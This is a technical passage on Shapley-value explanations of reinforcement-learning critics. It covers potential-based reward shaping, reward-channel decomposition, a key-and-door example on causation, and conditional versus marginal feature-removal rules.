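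Labelling value estimates by reward channel sometimes exposes an error without running new episodes. Juozapaitis and colleagues found large positive estimates for channels that contain only penalties in a lunar-landing agent that used the Hybrid Reward Architecture. They traced this to the optimiser, which can produce small positive values early in training that later updates amplify. They doubted that anyone would have noticed the error in an undivided estimate, where the total would hide a penalty with the wrong sign.

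### Rewards that only guide learning

Designers often add shaping rewards, small rewards for progress that help an agent learn when the real reward is rare. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed in 1999 how to do this without changing which policies are best. The designer chooses a potential $\Phi(s)$, a number for each state that can express how promising the state looks. Each move from $s$ to $s'$ then adds $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward.

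Over a whole episode the extra payments collapse. Each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, except at the two ends. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) gives the result for an episode of $T$ steps that starts in $s_0$:

$$G'=G+\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes that in finite-length episodes, the potential of every terminal state must be zero. Shaping then changes the return from $s$ by exactly $-\Phi(s)$ under any policy.

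The effect on prediction attributions follows at once. The new value function is $v^\pi-\Phi$, the policy and the steady-state distribution are the same, and the Shapley value is linear. So

$$\phi_i(v^\pi-\Phi)=\phi_i(v^\pi)-\phi_i(\Phi)$$

Each prediction share changes by the feature's share of the potential, and it is unaffected only where that share is zero.

For the outcome game in state $s$, every payoff is the return from $s$ under some policy, the partly blind one for that coalition. The blinded policies depend only on the original policy and its steady-state distribution, which shaping leaves alone when the policy is fixed. Each payoff therefore falls by the same $\Phi(s)$, and the constant cancels in every marginal contribution:

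$$\big[\tilde v_s(C\cup\{i\})-\Phi(s)\big]-\big[\tilde v_s(C)-\Phi(s)\big]=\tilde v_s(C\cup\{i\})-\tilde v_s(C)$$

Outcome attributions don't change. The same argument applies to the global game, where features stay hidden for the rest of the trip, because the collapse holds for any policy.

On the road, a natural potential is minus the number of miles left, so the vehicle earns 8 extra points for driving from the 10-mile sign to the 2-mile sign and 2 extra points for the last 2 miles.

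| State | Original value | Potential | Shaped value | Each feature's original prediction share | Each feature's shaped prediction share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Right, 10 miles) | 8 | −10 | 18 | −0.25 | +1.75 |
| (Left, 2 miles) | 9 | −2 | 11 | +0.25 | −1.75 |

The signs have reversed, although the vehicle drives exactly as before. "2 miles" used to raise the forecast because the goal was close, and now it lowers the forecast because most of the progress rewards have already been received. At the second junction, a left turn returns 11 and a right turn returns 1, so guessing returns 6 on average, and each feature's outcome share is still 2.5.

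The terminal condition is easy to break. If the designer keeps a potential of −3 when the vehicle leaves the map 3 miles from the goal, the right turn returns −2 instead of 1. Guessing then returns 4.5, and each outcome share rises to 3.25, because the shaping now penalizes bad endings.

A designer could also do much more than reverse signs. For any function $f$ of the state that is zero at terminal states, setting $\Phi=v^\pi-f$ makes the shaped value function exactly $f$. So the designer could produce any pattern of prediction shares that such a function gives, without changing the ranking of policies. If $f$ is zero everywhere, all the prediction shares are zero, but the direction and distance keep their outcome shares of 2.5. Prediction shares alone therefore place almost no limit on which rewards the task contains.

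These results are exact for true values. A neural critic trained on shaped rewards has its own errors, and the Shapley shares of those errors are added to the attributions, as in the previous formula. An agent that learns from scratch with shaping may also settle on a different, equally good policy, such as one that takes the other route at the first junction. Its outcome attributions can then differ, even though shaping does not change them for a fixed policy. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contains a similar caution about learners with nonlinear approximators and about policies that depend on the absolute level of a value.

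A potential can also change during training, and according to *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, this still preserves the best policies. A critic's Shapley shares would change as the designer improved the potential. Someone comparing explanations from two points in training could mistake this shift for a change in what the agent had learned about its task.

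Labelling rewards by channel would show how much came from shaping, since shaping is a channel like any other. In the lunar-landing task, Juozapaitis and colleagues found that shaping rewards for low speed and closeness to the landing pad dominated the agent's choices, even near the ground, where the penalty for crashing should have mattered most. Potential-based shaping can't have this effect. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) sets out that it lowers every action value in a state by the same $\Phi(s)$, so its contributions cancel in a comparison of two actions. Either the lander's shaping didn't meet the conditions for potential-based shaping or the channel estimates were inaccurate.

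Because of the same cancellation, an engineer can explain a critic without interference from shaping by attributing the difference between two action values, as in the comparison of north and south in Gridworld-A, instead of the value of the state.

### The key and the door

In all the road-sign examples, the sign affects the reward only by affecting the driving. A key can change the reward even when the agent's actions stay the same. Suppose every agent always walks to a door, where it receives a reward of 10 if it holds the key and 0 if it doesn't. Half of the agents hold the key, and an agent's position is independent of whether it does. There is no step penalty or discounting.

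An agent with the key has a value of 10, and the baseline is 5. Learning "has key" raises the forecast by 5 whether or not the position is already known, so its prediction share is +5. The outcome share of "has key" is 0 because the agent walks to the door no matter what it can see. The rain reading on the road had an outcome share of 0 for the same reason.

Taking the key away from the agent lowers its return from 10 to 0. Neither share equals this change. The prediction share compares the agent with an average agent, not one without the key. If 90% of the agents held a key, the baseline would be 9 and the share only +1, but losing the key would still lower the return by 10.

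The +5 does not show that the key earns the reward. Suppose a guard opens the door for half of the agents and gives each of them a souvenir key that fits no lock. The agents with keys still collect 10 and the others 0, so an accurate critic and both shares are the same as before. But taking the souvenir away would not change what an agent collects, because the guard has already opened the door. The table also includes an agent that makes one choice, at a fork between the locked door and a coin worth 2, and takes the coin if it has no key.

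| Situation | Prediction share of "has key" | Outcome share of "has key" | Return before and after someone takes the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key opens the door, agent always walks to it | +5 | 0 | 10, then 0 |
| Guard opens the door, key is a souvenir | +5 | 0 | 10, then 10 |
| Key opens the door, agent without it takes the coin | +4 | +4 | 10, then 2 |

The first two rows have the same attributions even though the world differs between them. In the third row, the outcome share is positive because an agent that can't see its key picks the coin half the time and averages 6.

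Labelling the rewards doesn't separate the first two rows either, since the whole +5 belongs to the door in both. Changing the critic's input also fails to separate them. If the engineer sets "has key" to false, the critic's output drops from 10 to 0 in both rows, even though the true return in the guard's case is still 10 for an agent without the key. The engineer can find out what the key does only by changing the environment itself.

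One could build a Shapley game on such changes. A coalition's payoff would be the average return when its features keep their values and an experimenter resets the others in the environment to values from randomly chosen visits. The agent would see all the features after the reset. The key's share in the three rows would be +5, 0 and +4. At the second junction, for a vehicle that follows the arrow, randomly repainting the signs would give 5 to the direction and 0 to the distance, as outcome attribution with marginal removal does.

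The new game and the outcome game agree there because the signs affect the outcome only through the driver. They disagree in the first row because the door also responds to the key. The new game requires a simulator or access to the real environment, and resets that make physical sense.

A prediction share is evidence that a feature is associated with more or less reward than average, according to the critic's estimates. An outcome share measures how much the agent gains by seeing the feature when it chooses. Splitting either share by channel also identifies the reward involved. To show that the feature caused the reward, you need the experiment, and to show that the reward still exists, you need recent returns.

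### How the removal rule changes the answer

Conditional and marginal removal give each channel the same total, though they can divide it differently among the features. Both give the channel's value in the state when every feature is known and its average over the agent's experience when none is, and the shares add up to the difference. Under either rule, the step cost accounts for +0.5 of the forecast at the second junction and the goal bonus for 0, while for outcomes the bonus accounts for all 5 points. Using a single reference state changes the baseline, so it can change the channel totals.

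Within a channel, the removal rule determines how the credit is divided among the features. Under marginal removal, the direction and the distance can even receive shares of a reward that doesn't vary on the route. Suppose the critic for the goal bonus correctly outputs 10 at both junctions, but outputs 14 for the unseen sign (Right, 2 miles) and 10 for the unseen sign (Left, 10 miles). At the second junction, the direction then gets −1 and the distance +1 from the goal bonus. These shares come entirely from the untested output of 14, and they cancel in the total.

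Conditional removal is more practical for error attributions because it needs only returns from visited states, which the engineer can record. Marginal removal also needs the true value of combinations such as a right arrow with 2 miles, and there is no true value if no junction has that sign.

For shaping, marginal removal gives a more readable answer than conditional removal when the potential is a known formula. Here the potential is minus the miles left, which depends only on the distance. At the first junction, marginal removal therefore gives the distance the potential's whole −4, while conditional removal gives −2 to each feature. The outcome result holds under any rule for hidden features, because the rule only determines which partly blind policy is used, and the shaping constant cancels for all of them.

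When features are duplicates, an attribution can credit the wrong cause. Suppose that in the first version of the door, where the key opens it, every agent with a key also carries a lamp. Conditional removal gives +2.5 to each. If the critic reads only the lamp, marginal removal gives the lamp +5 and the key 0, which correctly describes the critic but not what opens the door. Both features have an outcome share of 0 under either removal rule, since the agent walks to the door regardless. If an engineer takes the lamp from one agent and the key from another, the first agent collects 10 points and the second collects none.
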